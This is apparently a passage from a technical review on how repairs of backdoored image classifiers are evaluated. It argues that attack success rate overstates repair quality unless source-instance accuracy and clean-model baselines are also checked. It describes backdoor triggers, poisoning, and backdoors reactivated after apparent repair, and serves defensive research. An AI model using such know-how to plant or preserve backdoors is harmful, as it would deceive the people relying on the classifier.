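BNA reduced SIG's ASR to 1.6% and kept clean accuracy at 87.2%, but its SIA was only 33.6%, which is 53.6 points below its clean accuracy. The network assigned about 65% of the triggered images to classes that were neither source nor target. ARGD had nearly the same SIA, but it had also more than halved the network's clean accuracy. General damage to the network therefore explains most of ARGD's low SIA, but it can't explain BNA's.

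The trigger may still act on the network. BNA relies on an estimated trigger, and if the estimate is poor, the correction may move activations to the wrong place and produce a new mistake. Alternatively, the stripes may make the pictures hard for any network to recognise, even one that never had a backdoor. Other repairs' high scores ruled this out for the patch attack, but no repair in the table got above 34% for SIG. SAU reached 58.0% against the same kind of attack, which suggests room for improvement, but this was on a different network and perhaps with stripes of a different strength.

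Testing a never-backdoored network on the same triggered images would help decide between them. Its accuracy on those images is the clean-model baseline. *RAB*, by Weber and colleagues, supports using this standard because it defines a defence as successful if a triggered input gets the same label as it would if the training data had never contained the trigger. An attacker would then have gained nothing by planting the trigger.

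If a clean network's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary images to 40% on striped ones, the stripes themselves would account for almost all of BNA's 54-point gap, and the repair would have worked about as well as possible. If the clean network still classified 85% of striped images correctly, the stripes would account for only seven points of the gap. The other 47 would come from a surviving part of the backdoor or from a faulty repair.

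By the same calculation, the backdoor accounts for about 11 of the 13 points lost in the Swedish-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues. A fair comparison needs the same network design and training procedure for both models, and preferably several training runs of each.

Li and colleagues don't report the clean network's accuracy on SIG images. Values published elsewhere vary widely with the trigger:

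- *Spam filters.* *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) tested clean filters with about 97% accuracy. Adding the trigger to legitimate messages left accuracy close to normal, so this trigger seems to hide nothing.
- *Constructed patches.* *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) put patches on images for two clean classifiers, which still got more than half of the images right. These were patches that the researchers had constructed to attack backdoored networks, so the result is only a rough guide to an attacker's original trigger.
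- *Triggers that push towards the target.* *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) used alterations that already resemble the target class to a network. They produced the target label in 41% to 76% of cases on clean classifiers and 82% to 97% on backdoored ones.

The last of these papers reports ASR, but its figures also set an upper limit on SIA. If none of the images belonged to the target class, the clean classifiers recognised at most 59% of them with the least effective alteration and at most 24% with the most effective. With the most effective alteration, a repaired network with an SIA of 24% might therefore have recovered completely.

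In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) compared backdoored networks with their clean counterparts on the same triggered samples. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the backdoored network classified 93% of triggered ships as trucks and the clean one classified 33% as trucks, so the backdoor added 60 points. In another, with a different network design, the figures for triggered cars classified as trucks were 95% and 91%. The backdoor added only 4 points there, and the trigger alone caused nearly all of the effect. Eggen and colleagues applied the comparison to ASR, but anyone who has both networks and the true labels can do the same for SIA.

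These values don't settle the SIG case. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* also tests a wave pattern, but it reports ASR for clean models, and its wave changes pixels by at most 6 brightness levels. Li and colleagues use a strength of 20, presumably on the same scale.

A network might also do badly on striped images because it wasn't trained on any. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) uses a measure that can distinguish this from a loss of information. It adds the trigger to every training and test image, keeps the true labels, trains a network on the training images and calls its accuracy on the test images "triggered accuracy". If triggered accuracy is high while the clean-model baseline is low, the objects are still identifiable, but an ordinary network hasn't learned to handle the pattern. If both are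 low, the trigger has probably destroyed information that no repair can recover.

### The correct label comes back

BNA's result on the A2O patch attack shows a successful repair. ACC was 90.3%, ASR 1.4% and SIA 88.4%, with a gap of only 2.0 points. The other-class rate was 10.3%, close to the network's 9.7% error rate on clean images. Altogether, the network misclassified 11.7% of triggered images, so the patch caused about two extra errors per hundred images.

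I-BAU had a lower ASR than BNA on this attack, 0.9%, but its SIA was also five points lower. Most of that difference comes from I-BAU's lower clean accuracy, 85.0%. The patch itself reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both repaired networks.

Even the small gaps that remain may not be entirely due to the backdoor. In the measurements by Li and colleagues, L2 and WaNet shifted a clean network's activations the most, and BNA's gaps in the A2O attacks were also largest for those triggers, at 6.2 and 4.2 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 for the other four. With only six triggers, this is weak evidence that some triggers slightly disturb any network.

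In the A2A chessboard attack, BNA's SIA was about two points higher than its ACC. This is possible because in an A2A attack BNA applies its correction to clean images too, which can lower ACC. A negative gap between ACC and SIA therefore doesn't mean that the trigger helps the network classify images.

What counts as a high SIA depends on the task. BNA's results on other datasets, again for A2O attacks, make this clear:

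| Dataset and trigger | ACC | ASR | SIA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, patch | 94.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 1.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 51.8% | 0.4% | 49.7% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 67.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, chessboard | 68.6% | 5.2% | 58.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 67.9% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 15.6 |

An SIA of 49.7% on Tiny ImageNet is close to full recovery, because the network classifies only 51.8% of clean images correctly. The higher SIA of 52.2% for the L2 trigger on CIFAR-100 is a worse result, because the trigger still lowers accuracy by almost 16 points. Li and colleagues describe the SIA values on these datasets as uniformly high, which overstates the L2 result. They also write that ASR was below 1.3% in every case, but their table gives 5.2% for the chessboard trigger.

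A high SIA shows that the tested trigger no longer overrides the evidence for an image's true class. SIA measures the network's output, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens inside the network. The network can label an image correctly while the image's features are still altered, as long as the true class gets the highest score. *BDFirewall*, by Li and colleagues, nevertheless treats SIA as a test of whether a defence has restored an image's original features.

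The overall SIA can also mask differences between source classes. An SIA of 88.4% over nine classes could mean 92% on eight of them and about 60% on the ninth.

A high ASR after a repair usually means that the backdoor still works. For example, NAD left ASR at 71.3% on the A2A patch attack, where a clean network would make the mistakes the attacker wants only about 1% of the time. A high ASR is much weaker evidence when the trigger can also fool a clean network. In Eggen and colleagues' cars-to-trucks experiment, a defence that removed the backdoor perfectly would still leave ASR at about 91%.

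A badly damaged network can also have a misleading ASR. After repair with I-BAU, a network with a label-consistent backdoor had a clean accuracy of 17.4% and an ASR of 49.4%. Li and colleagues may be right to count this as a failure to remove the backdoor, but a network that misclassifies 83% of clean images might assign the target label to many images whether or not they have the trigger. The share of clean images from other classes that receive the target label would show how much of the 49.4% is due to the trigger.

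### Has the attacker failed anyway?

One reasonable objection to focusing on SIA is that, once an attack rarely succeeds, a low SIA is a quality problem, like low clean accuracy, and not a security problem. An attacker who wanted triggered ships to become trucks has failed once the network no longer classifies them as trucks, whatever label it gives them instead. After MCR's repair of the A2A patch attack, the attacker got the intended label one time in ten, no better than guessing. Huo and Wolter's position, that restoring the original category is not the defender's responsibility, leads to much the same conclusion.

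The attacker can still make the network fail at will. MCR's network correctly classified 88% of pictures without the patch but only 8% with it. Its ordinary errors fall on pictures nobody selected, whereas the attacker decides which pictures get the patch and when. An attacker who originally wanted a particular wrong label may be satisfied with any wrong label. If the network gives all patched pictures the same new label, the attacker can also choose pictures for which that label is useful.

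How much this matters depends on how people use the classifier. The objection is strongest when only the target label is valuable to the attacker and every other label is harmless. Such cases are probably less common than they seem. For example, a face-recognition network might control a door that opens for any of several employees. If the network stops identifying the attacker as one employee but starts identifying them as another, ASR falls but the door still opens.

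Covering the object can make any classifier fail, and no repair can prevent that. Errors should therefore count against a defence only if the same trigger would not cause them in a network without a backdoor, so the clean-model baseline matters here too. For MCR on the patch attack, nearly all of the 80-point gap is additional loss, since other repairs recognised most of the patched pictures. For BNA on SIG, the additional loss could be most of the 54 points or almost none of them.

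## What large benchmarks found, and how composite scores treat recovery

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared seven repairs, including their own, on one network design, mostly with CIFAR-10. Two much larger comparisons from 2024 also measured whether triggered images got their correct labels back, and their results are less encouraging. Both combine the basic measures into summary scores, some of which can be high even when a repair has restored almost no correct labels.

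### BackdoorBench's plot of recovery

For *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, using four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. The full grid would have 15,360 combinations, but they report 11,492 evaluations. Their overview plots cover one design, PreAct-ResNet18, at a poisoning ratio of 5%.

One plot compares clean accuracy (ACC) with attack success rate (ASR). Most defended networks have nearly the same clean accuracy as undefended ones, so Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences weaken the backdoor without much harm to ordinary classification.

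Another plot compares robust accuracy, their name for SIA, with ASR. It includes the diagonal line where ASR + SIA = 1. If every image that stopped getting the attacker's label got its correct label instead, the network's point would slide along this line. Wu and colleagues treat a point's distance from the line as a sign of poor recovery. That distance is

(1 − ASR − SIA) ÷ √2,

which is the other-class rate divided by about 1.41.

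Overall, the distances were smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes increases in the same order, from 10 to 43, 100 and 200. Wu and colleagues see this as support for their intuition that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more labels.

Ordinary errors explain much of this pattern. The table gives the clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues report for networks without a backdoor. The next column gives the distance that would remain if a repair completely removed the trigger's effect and ASR fell to zero.

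| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Distance from ordinary errors alone | Images per class in 5% of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.7% | 0.04 | 250 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 98.1% | 0.01 | about 46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 71.0% | 0.21 | 25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.8% | 0.30 | 25 |

On Tiny ImageNet, an unattacked network misclassifies 42% of clean images, and such errors would appear in the plot as failed recovery even after a perfect repair. The plot has the same problem on CIFAR-100.

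Ordinary errors can't explain why the distances were larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, because a clean network makes less than a third as many errors on GTSRB. Lucky guesses don't explain it either, because they differ little between the two datasets. If a repair left 20% of triggered images with random labels, about 2% of all triggered images would be correct by chance on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on GTSRB.

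The amount of clean data may matter more. Several of the defences, including plain fine-tuning, NAD and Neural Cleanse (NC), retrain the network on 5% of the training set. That is about 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 46 on GTSRB, so the repaired traffic-sign networks may have had too few examples. A fairer test would give the defender the same number of images per class on every dataset and compare SIA with clean accuracy.

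### Four summary scores

Wu and colleagues also reduce each result to a single number. The defence effectiveness rate (DER), which comes from the paper that proposed FT-SAM, combines the fall in ASR with any loss of clean accuracy. The robust improvement rate (RIR), which Wu and colleagues introduce, uses the rise in SIA instead of the fall in ASR:

- DER = [max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, ACC before − ACC after) + 1] ÷ 2
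- RIR = [max(0, SIA after − SIA before) − max(0, ACC before − ACC after) + 1] ÷ 2

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5 on both, so 0.5 is a failure.

In their 2024 survey, Dunnett and colleagues use two ratios, the accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) and the recovery difference ratio (RDR):

- ARR = (ACC before − ACC after) ÷ ACC before
- RDR = (ACC before − SIA after) ÷ ACC before

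ARR is the share of the original accuracy that the repair loses on clean images. RDR is the share of that accuracy still missing on triggered images. Lower is better for both. Without any repair, ARR is 0, and RDR is close to 1 if the attack is strong.

The all-to-all patch attack, on which MCR restored so few labels, shows how much the choice of score matters. The figures for ACC, ASR and SIA below come from Li and colleagues, and the four scores follow from the formulas:

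| Repair | ACC | ASR | SIA | DER | RIR | ARR | RDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 86.6% | 4.3% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| MCR | 88.4% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| ANP | 84.9% | 12.0% | 72.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| BNA | 89.5% | 1.9% | 88.4% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

For MCR, ASR fell by 0.766 and clean accuracy by 0.028, so DER is (0.766 − 0.028 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.87. SIA rose by only 0.038, so RIR is (0.038 − 0.028 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.50, the same as for no repair.

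MCR scores almost as well as BNA on DER and slightly better than ANP. Yet the network correctly classifies 72% of patched images after ANP and only 8% after MCR. MCR scores far worse than the other two on both RIR and RDR.

Changing the weights in DER would not solve this problem, because a score that uses only ASR and clean accuracy doesn't measure which labels triggered images get when the attack fails.

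DER can produce an even worse ranking under an all-to-one attack. Suppose a repair left predictions on clean images unchanged but made the network classify every patched image as a frog. Against the all-to-one patch attack, its DER would be 0.98, higher than BNA's 0.97, but its RIR would be 0.54, compared with 0.92 for BNA.

In BackdoorBench, most defences had a high DER against the *BadNets* patch, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences can easily eliminate this attack. The scores support that conclusion only if eliminating the attack means making the target label rare. Most defences had a low DER against blended pictures, which is stronger evidence about recovery. When the original attack is strong, a low DER means that ASR stayed high or clean accuracy fell sharply, and either one limits SIA.

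Wu and colleagues recognise that recovery matters, since they plot it and define a score for it, RIR. But their overview gives DER instead of RIR for each pair of attack and defence. Of the ten further analyses they list, six use ASR to measure performance and none uses robust accuracy.

### What the recovery scores leave out

RIR also has a weakness, because a gain in SIA can offset a loss of clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave ARGD only ten clean images per class against the all-to-one patch attack, the resulting network had an ACC of 49.5% and an SIA of 47.3%. Its RIR was 0.51, almost the same as MCR's 0.50 in the table. But ARGD's network classified both clean and patched images poorly, while MCR's did poorly only on patched images.

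ARR and RDR distinguish these cases if readers look at both. For ARGD they are 0.46 and 0.48, and for MCR they are 0.03 and 0.91. Subtracting them gives

RDR − ARR = (ACC after − SIA after) ÷ ACC before.

When someone adds the trigger, a network repaired with ARGD loses 2% of the original accuracy, while one repaired with MCR loses 88%.

None of the four scores accounts for how much the trigger itself obscures the image. BNA has an RDR of 0.64 against SIG, the striped trigger, but that score doesn't show whether a clean network could have classified the same images correctly. One solution would be to replace the original accuracy in RDR with a clean network's accuracy on the triggered images. BNA's SIA is 33.6%, so its adjusted RDR would be 0.16 if the clean network's accuracy were 40%, and 0.60 if it were 85%.

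### The survey of sixteen repairs

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 repairs, none of them their own, whereas Li and colleagues included their own repair in their comparison. They combined eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning ratios into 288 attack scenarios. For each scenario, they gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and repeated each setting with ten random selections of images. They ran 122,236 experiments in total.

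FT-SAM and SAU were the best repairs overall. Both usually reduced ASR to a low level, and their results varied less than those of the other methods. But their RDR varied widely and remained poor.

Some loss of recovery is unavoidable when the backdoor still works on a few images or the repair lowers clean accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues found that RDR was often higher than these two causes could explain. The repaired networks must therefore have given many triggered images wrong labels other than the target, even though they could classify clean images.

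The survey is also a better test of whether recovery gets harder with more classes, because the defender had the same number of images per class on each dataset and RDR adjusts for the network's original accuracy. Median RDR still rose from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB and again to Tiny ImageNet for most of the leading repairs. The exceptions were SAU and CLP, a pruning method that needs no data.

So ordinary errors and the amount of clean data per class don't seem to fully explain the difference between the datasets. The number of classes may not be the cause, though, because the images differ too. For several repairs, ASR also rose on the harder datasets, so some of the lost recovery came from backdoors that still worked. Training networks on 10, 50 and 100 classes from a single dataset would be a cleaner test.

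Results also depended on the type of attack. Models with blended-image triggers were among the hardest to repair, as in BackdoorBench. The patch results agree less well. Both ASR and RDR varied considerably for most repairs, though FT-SAM and SAU were exceptions, at least on ASR. Many of the survey's tests used much less clean data than BackdoorBench, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

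Dunnett and colleagues reviewed 18 repair methods and found that only SAU's developers had measured whether their method restored correct labels. Researchers who tune a method to lower ASR cannot tell when one setting restores more labels than another.

The user of a suspect model cannot measure ASR or RDR, so they can only tune a repair to keep ARR low. ARR alone is a poor guide, because leaving the backdoored network unchanged gives a perfect ARR of zero.

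### A repair designed to restore labels

A year after the survey, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, proposed invertible masking using selection (IMS), a pruning-based repair that learns two opposite masks. The ordinary mask is meant to switch off the parts of the network that serve only the backdoor, while the inverse mask switches off parts essential for normal classification. Most of the network stays on under both masks.

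The inverse mask helps the defender imitate the unknown trigger. For each clean image, IMS searches for an alteration that changes the original network's prediction and makes the inverse-masked network predict the same wrong label. Because the inverse-masked network lacks parts that are important for normal classification, the alteration has to rely on what remains, including the backdoor. IMS then adjusts the ordinary mask so that the pruned network gives the altered image the label the original network gave the clean one.

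That last step directly rewards recovery, which SAU's objective does not.

Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS on the same number of attack scenarios as in the survey, with the same attacks, datasets and network designs. Each cell below gives the median ARR / ASR / RDR in per cent:

| Repair | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 3.2 / 29.5 / 66.5 | 6.2 / 6.0 / 56.1 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 36.7 |
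| ANP | 0.0 / 51.4 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 25.2 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 16.7 / 56.9 |
| RNP | 0.0 / 71.1 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 89.6 |
| IMS | 17.3 / 5.6 / 38.9 | 9.8 / 4.7 / 28.5 | 6.5 / 4.2 / 21.2 |
| BTI-DBF | 26.0 / 4.6 / 56.4 | 14.7 / 2.4 / 45.2 | 7.8 / 1.9 / 24.4 |
| FT-SAM | 19.0 / 4.6 / 55.3 | 3.6 / 4.8 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 3.3 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 23.5 / 1.9 / 57.7 | 11.6 / 2.0 / 42.1 | 4.5 / 2.3 / 37.1 |

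With 100 images per class, SAU has a lower ASR than FT-SAM but a much higher RDR. If the original network were 90% accurate, SAU's RDR of 37.1% would mean an SIA of about 57%, while FT-SAM's 15.5% would mean about 76%. A user who chose the method with the lower ASR would therefore get the classifier that is less accurate on triggered images.

Lost clean accuracy and surviving backdoors explain little of SAU's RDR. With an original accuracy of 90%, an ARR of 4.5% and an ASR of 2.3% would together account for an RDR of about 7%. The other 30 points would come from triggered images that received a wrong label other than the attacker's target. This calculation is rough because the three medians may come from different experiments. Some of the triggers also cover the whole picture, so a clean network might have misclassified some of those images too.

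IMS has the best RDR with 2 or 10 images per class, even though SAU and BTI-DBF have lower ASRs in both settings. This fits the idea that rewarding the correct label helps, but the comparison can't prove it, because IMS also prunes the model while SAU and BTI-DBF retrain it. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM recovers more labels than IMS and has a median ARR of zero. Dunnett and colleagues call IMS competitive with FT-SAM here, which is generous because IMS is about six points worse in both RDR and ARR.

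RNP, another pruning method, illustrates the problem with choosing a repair by ARR. Its median ARR is zero throughout, but its ASR is above 70% and its RDR is about 90%. It seems to have typically preserved the backdoor along with the clean accuracy.

The results for ANP are also much worse here than in Li and colleagues' experiments. ANP's SIA, averaged over the six triggers in their main all-to-one tests, corresponds to an RDR of about 30%, compared with a median of 56.9% here, both with 100 clean images per class. Li and colleagues tuned each competing method, while the survey used default or published settings for most methods, and IMS's developers followed the survey's procedure. The harder datasets and different mix of attacks probably contribute to the gap too.

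A high RDR can have different causes, so it is easiest to interpret next to ASR. Dunnett and colleagues also applied IMS to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, trained on traffic signs. Against IAB, the attack that generates a separate trigger for each image, the median ASR with 100 images per class was 67.3% and the median RDR was 67.4%. Since these networks classify almost 99% of clean signs correctly, the figures suggest that nearly every image that escaped the target label was classified correctly. The high RDR therefore came mostly from images that still received the target label. SAU also has a high RDR in the main table, but almost no images there still received the target label, so most of the failures were images given other wrong labels.

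### What researchers report

The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covers 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. It sorts their metrics into task performance, detection and efficiency. Task performance consists of clean accuracy, ASR and certified accuracy. Recovery has no category of its own. A paper that reported SIA would presumably fall under "Other", so the review doesn't show how many papers reported it.

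Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations for better evaluations, including that researchers publish their code, repeat their experiments, report running times and measure clean accuracy when there is no attack. These are sensible, but none involves checking whether triggered inputs get their correct labels back. Researchers could follow all eleven and still describe a repair like MCR's as a partial success.

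Their own experiments, more than 3,000 of them, mostly compare defences by ASR and clean accuracy. These measures can sometimes rule out recovery. For example, the networks whose clean accuracy fell to almost zero on ImageNet-1K are very unlikely to classify triggered pictures correctly. But where clean accuracy stayed high and ASR fell, SIA could be high or low.

Abad and colleagues also introduce a consistency score, which measures how much a defence's ASR varies between datasets. I-BAU and a training method called Trap and Replace did very well on it, partly because their networks had stopped working on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues point out that both methods had cut clean accuracy there to nearly zero.

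Abad and colleagues ran one patch attack on CIFAR-100 ten times against each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. SIA can't exceed 1 − ASR, so it must also be unstable whenever ASR swings between low and very high values. A good SIA from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a defence restores labels reliably.

Recent defences do not all report recovery. IMS, NT-ML and *BDFirewall* (all 2025) and *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) report some version of it, though not all use the same name or formula. *InstantForget* (2026) does not report it. These examples are too few to show a trend, but they show that measuring recovery has not become a standard requirement.

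Measuring SIA takes little extra work, so effort can't be the reason studies omit it. To calculate ASR, researchers already run the repaired network on triggered images and compare its predictions with the target class. For SIA, they compare the same predictions with the recorded true classes. The BackdoorBench software, which both the survey and the IMS experiments used, already includes this calculation.

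## What a restored label does not prove

High source-instance accuracy (SIA) does not prove that a repair has removed the backdoor. In the all-to-one patch attack on CIFAR-10, BNA, the repair that corrects activations, restored nearly all the labels it could, but the backdoor remained because BNA leaves the trained weights unchanged. Removing the correction would return the network to its original attack success rate (ASR) of almost 96%.

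### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that a repair worked, they may mean any of these:

- The trigger used in the test no longer determines the label.
- No similar trigger does so either, or at least no more often than in a network that never had a backdoor.
- The backdoor is gone from the weights.

A high SIA measured with the original trigger supports only the claim that this trigger has lost its effect. A repair might train a network to ignore a white patch in the bottom right corner but not a grey patch, or a white one slightly higher up. Testing whether similar triggers have also lost their effect requires a comparison with a clean network, because a carefully altered image can fool even a clean network.

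If no part of the backdoor remained in the weights, similar triggers should have no special effect. But finding that they have no special effect doesn't prove the backdoor is gone, because a method like BNA could, in principle, block every variant of a trigger while leaving the backdoor in the weights.

The weakest claim is enough only if the user keeps the repaired classifier exactly as it is, with no further training, and the attacker never changes the trigger.

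### Measuring what remains inside the network

To test whether repairs remove the backdoor itself, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, introduced the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). It compares the activations of the repaired network with those of the backdoored network and a clean one:

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons whose activations the trigger changes most.
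2. Record the activations of those neurons on a set of triggered images. Do the same for the neurons in the same positions in the repaired and clean networks.
3. For each layer, calculate how similar the repaired network's activations are to the backdoored network's, and how similar the clean network's are. The similarity score is 1 if two networks have the same pattern of likenesses and differences among the images.
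4. Rescale the result so that the backdoored network scores 1 and the clean network scores 0, then average over the layers.

If S_R is the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one and S_C is the clean network's, the value for one layer is

(S_R − S_C) ÷ (1 − S_C).

For example, if S_R is 0.85 and S_C is 0.40, the value is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. On this scale, the repaired network is three quarters of the way from the clean network to the backdoored one.

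Zhu and colleagues found that BEC stayed high in repaired networks even when ASR was close to zero. Networks with almost the same ASR could also have quite different BECs. On CIFAR-10, SAU left an average ASR of 2.1% over seven attacks, and feature shift tuning (FST), a fine-tuning method that resets the network's final layer, left 2.4%. But BEC was relatively low for SAU and notably high for FST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that resetting the layer mainly interrupts the backdoor's effect on the output. The earlier layers could then respond to the trigger much as before, but the new final layer no longer turns that response into the target label.

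The same network could also have a high SIA, but Zhu and colleagues didn't report it, so their results don't show how often this happens.

BEC can also be high for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so the two are likely to have similar activations anyway. In a separately trained clean network, the neuron in a given position may serve a completely different function, which would lower S_C and raise the coefficient. In the example above, using a better-matched clean network with an S_C of 0.70 would reduce the value from 0.75 to 0.50, with no change to the repaired network.

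One could check for this by repeating the calculation with neurons that hardly respond to the trigger. If these neurons gave similar values, BEC would mostly be measuring the two networks' common origin.

Still, BEC seems to measure something that matters for security. For most attacks, Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation between a repaired network's BEC and how easily they could reactivate its backdoor. But they compared only six repairs, so the strength of the correlation is uncertain.

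### Recovery when the trigger changes

Researchers have reactivated backdoors in repaired networks whose ASR had fallen almost to zero. This is direct evidence that a low ASR does not prove a backdoor has been removed, but the strength of that evidence depends on how clean networks respond to the same test.

Zhu and colleagues compared repaired networks with clean ones. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, altered triggers produced the target label for 93.9% of images on the repaired networks and 85.0% on the clean ones. The difference is only about nine points, so most of the effect would have occurred without any backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 71.0% and 39.8%, which is much better evidence that part of the backdoor had survived.

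These experiments measured how often the target label returned. In their 2025 paper on invertible pruning masks, Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often the network recovered the true label. They tested three repairs on German traffic signs, using five attacks and two network designs, and gave the defender 100 clean images per class. They reported the result as the recovery difference ratio (RDR), the share of the original accuracy still missing on triggered images, so a lower RDR is better.

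The table shows averages over the ten combinations. The last two columns are rough estimates that assume the original networks were 98% accurate.

| Repair | ASR with altered triggers | RDR | Approximate SIA | Approximate other-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | 60.4% | 69.0% | 30% | 9% |
| SAU | 40.3% | 66.8% | 32% | 27% |
| FT-SAM | 61.1% | 64.7% | 35% | 4% |

SAU has the lowest ASR, about 20 points below the other two. But all three are within about four points of each other on recovery, where SAU is slightly behind FT-SAM. SAU prevented many of the errors the attacker wanted, but the networks often gave those images another wrong label. Dunnett and colleagues similarly conclude that SAU is better at preventing targeted errors but doesn't necessarily prevent untargeted ones.

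SAU had a lower ASR than FT-SAM in nine of the ten combinations, but a better RDR in only three. Against the patch attack on MobileNet, for example, SAU's ASR was 44.1%, 14 points lower than FT-SAM's, but its RDR was 74.6%, 14 points worse.

SAU's average RDR also depends heavily on one very good result. Against the patch attack on the other network, a ResNet, its ASR was 0.4% and its RDR was 23.9%. Without that combination, SAU would have the worst average RDR of the three, at 71.6%.

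(The caption to these results describes a higher RDR as better, which must be a mistake. In one case ASR was 98.2% and RDR was 98.3%. If the second figure measured success, the network would have given nearly every image both the target label and the correct one.)

Dunnett and colleagues don't report how a clean network handles the same altered images. The alterations alone may cause some of the failures to recover the correct label, so these RDRs don't measure how much of each backdoor survived. They do show that ASR and recovery can rank repairs differently when the trigger changes, as they can with the original.

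### What a defender cannot observe

All these measurements require knowing the trigger. The defender in the 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues has clean images and their true labels, and lacks only T(x), the image with the trigger added. Without it, the defender can't calculate ASR or SIA.

Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for source-instance accuracy. In the all-to-all patch attack, clean accuracy was almost the same after MCR as after BNA, so a user with one of these networks couldn't have used it to tell whether the repair had restored the labels.

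Published results can also depend on information that a user wouldn't have. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that BackdoorBench uses ASR on the test set to choose the pruning threshold for ANP. They measured the effect of this choice on a control network trained like the backdoored one, but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. ANP lowered the control's clean accuracy by 2.49 points with the benchmark's threshold and by 6.44 points with a threshold chosen without knowing ASR. Clean accuracy is a rough upper limit on SIA, so a user who can't measure ASR might also restore fewer labels than the benchmark suggests.

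A user who later catches some real triggered images can label them by hand and count how many the repaired network gets right, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of SIA. If the network correctly labelled nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to almost 100%.

### Testing with an estimated trigger

The defender can instead stamp a reverse-engineered trigger on clean images, run them through the repaired network and compare the predictions with the true labels. This gives estimates of the attack success rate and source-instance accuracy for the real trigger.

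The 2021 experiments by Li and colleagues make this look promising. They estimated triggers for backdoored CIFAR-10 networks using 100 clean images per class, then compared the ASR of the real and estimated triggers before any repair:

| Trigger | One source class: real | One source class: estimated | Nine source classes: real | Nine source classes: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
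| Single pixel | 94.9% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| White patch | 94.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

In four of the six cases, the estimated trigger worked better than the real one. This is unsurprising because the estimation procedure searches for any pattern that makes the network predict the target class. A high attack success rate shows that the search found such a pattern, but not that the pattern is the attacker's trigger.

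Agreement between the real and estimated triggers before repair isn't enough. Let d be the share of images that a network labels differently depending on which of the two triggers they carry. The two triggers' ASRs can differ by at most d, and so can their SIAs. Before repair, d must be small if both triggers almost always produce the target label. For the single pixel with one source class, the real trigger failed on 5.1% of images and the estimated one on 1.0%, so d was at most about 6.1%.

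But d describes the network before repair. Repair changes the network, and the earlier figures don't limit the new value of d. Two patterns that led to the same label by partly different routes may have different effects once the repair blocks one of those routes.

This happened in the pruned face-recognition network described earlier. After pruning, the real trigger's ASR was about 77 points higher than the estimated trigger's, so d must have been at least 77%.

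The test is weakest when the defender has already used the same estimated trigger for the repair, as in Neural Cleanse (NC). A high source-instance accuracy (SIA) on new images with that trigger shows that the training generalised to new images, but not that it generalised to the real trigger.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared repairing networks with triggers estimated by BTI-DBF and repairing them with the attacker's real trigger, using correct labels in both cases. Both repairs gave a low ASR at first, but only the repair with the real trigger kept it low after further training. They conclude that current estimation methods miss some of the features a backdoored network has learned.

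An estimated trigger is still useful for finding failed repairs. If it produces the target label after repair but has little effect on a comparable clean network, the defender has good reason to reject the repair. If it no longer produces the target label, the result is weaker evidence that the repair worked. The evidence would be stronger if the defender kept one estimated trigger out of the repair and used it only for testing, or searched the repaired network for new triggers with a different method. Even then, the defender would still be uncertain about the real trigger.

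### Checks that would support the stronger claims

Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can run tests that a user cannot. To support the claim about similar triggers, they can vary the original trigger's position, colour, size and strength and report ASR, SIA and the other-class rate for each version. They should report the worst result alongside the average, because an attacker can choose the version that works best. They should also test a clean network on the same images, for the same reason they need a clean-model baseline with the original trigger.

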